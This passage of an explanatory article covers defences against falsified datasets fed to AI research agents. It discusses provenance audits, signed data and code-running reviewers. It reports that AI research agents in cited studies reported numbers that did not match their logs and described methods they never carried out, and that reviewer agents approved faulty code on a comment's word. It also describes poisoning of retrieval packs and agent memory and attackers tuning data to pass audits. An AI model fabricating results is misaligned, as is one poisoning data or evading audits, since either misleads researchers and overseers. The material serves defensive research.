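The problem is worse for a new research question. The first genuine dataset on a subject has no citations, few downloads and nothing to compare it with, and the same is true of a completely fabricated one. An audit strict enough to reject the fabricated dataset could also discourage agents from using the newest genuine work.

The attacker in the experiment also didn't prepare for the audit. Gyevnár and colleagues have published the audit's instructions for others to use, so an attacker could run it on a draft of the manipulated data and revise the data until they passed. Attacks on training data became much more successful when the attacker planned for the defence, and the same could happen here. The researchers say that defending against more determined attackers might require changes to the models or several defences at once.

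### Signed datasets

A digital signature gives an agent evidence that doesn't depend on popularity or plausible statistics. The publisher signs a dataset's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the publisher signed exactly these files. C2PA, an industry coalition that sets standards for recording the origin of digital media, describes in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* how a signed credential can reveal later changes to a dataset. If Our World in Data signed its fertility figures, an attacker's altered copy would lack a valid signature from the publisher.

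But an attacker can also sign a false dataset under another name. C2PA (2025) states that its credentials do not indicate whether the provenance information is true. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) studied a small computer that answers questions from signed packs of documents. The device's stricter checks rejected packs signed with unknown or revoked keys but accepted a poisoned pack with a valid signature. The device retrieved false passages for all 30 target questions, and the attack succeeded on 14. Checking the answers against the retrieved passages reduced that number only to 13, because the false passages supported the false answers.

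Signatures on an agent's stored memory have the same strength and weakness. In *SMSR* (2026), a signature check cut the success rate of attacks with unsigned entries from at least 93% to zero, while a content filter barely helped. Poisoned entries with valid signatures still reached the model, so the protection depends on who can obtain a trusted key and what they have to prove first. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that trusted third parties could certify that a dataset is real, especially in fields where data are easy to invent but difficult to collect.

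A signature also has to cover every file in a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on AI models whose developers sign the main files but not the templates and metadata, which an attacker can then change. Signing the whole release prevents this attack. A dataset's README and loading program also need to be signed, because both contained false claims in the 450 trials.

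MLCommons (2026), an industry group, added records of a dataset's history, or provenance, to Croissant, its format for describing datasets. A record can link a file to its source data and list the processing steps and the people or software responsible. An agent could follow the link from an altered table to the original and compare the two. However, an uploader could falsely name a respected source. *Attestream* (2026) makes a similar criticism of ordinary dataset documentation and proposes records that both the provider and the recipient sign. Such records might also help people find the studies that used a dataset after someone exposes it as false.

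Reliable information about a source helps only if the agent acts on it. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, gave models the same statement with either a trusted or an untrusted source. Changing the source changed the model's action in 5.4% of cases where the statement was competing evidence and 1.7% where it was supporting evidence. The models noticed the source to some extent, but untrusted statements still influenced them. A program that blocks unsigned data before it reaches the agent would be more dependable than a label the agent has to interpret.

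Blocking unsigned data would also exclude most honest datasets until signing became common, and it wouldn't stop every attack. *ProvenAI* (2026) points out that an attacker who can't falsify data or forge signatures may still shape an agent's conclusions by influencing which genuine documents it retrieves.

### Reviewers that run the code

A reviewer may catch a false finding in an agent's write-up, but not from the text alone. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) notes that a text-only AI reviewer couldn't tell whether someone had made up all the results of a paper's ablation studies, which test a system with parts removed. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), reviewers with access to the code and logs gave lower scores to papers by all three agents tested. They found numbers that didn't match the logs, and methods the agents had never carried out.

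*FactReview* (2026) runs a paper's code to test its claims. In a study, reviewers using its reports found an average of 9.4 problems per paper instead of 5.6 and spent 74.1% less time reviewing.

The largest trial of AI research agents so far points the same way. Times Higher Education reports that 936 agents each wrote one study over 12 weeks and that one laboratory set up a journal for their work. Running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text. According to Báo Mới's Vietnamese news report *Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ*, checking important review comments in this way overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. Those 156 cases all had serious comments to check, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all 936 studies were wrong.

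A reviewer with access to code won't necessarily run it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) found that agents reviewing software spent 75% of their steps reading and searching and only 8% running code. They opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but identified the fault in 56.2%. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because the programmer had said in both a comment and the description that it worked. The research agents that trusted a false README made much the same mistake.

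Reading can be enough when the code contradicts the paper. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a paper that claimed 1,000 random repetitions of a test. An AI reviewer read the code and found only 68 fixed ones.

A falsified dataset is harder to catch because the paper, code and data all agree, so a rerun may only make the reviewer more confident in the false finding. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a related weakness in reproduction studies, where a rerun with a wrong result can count as a success because it is close to the published figure. To detect the forgery, the reviewer would need checks on the table itself, like those in the provenance audit.

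*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) offers a better way to test such reviewers. It inserts errors of four types and three levels of severity into 30 real papers, then measures how many errors each of 12 AI systems finds and how often each system wrongly criticises the unaltered copies. Testing the provenance audit the same way with falsified datasets would show how subtle a forgery it can catch and how many genuine datasets it rejects.
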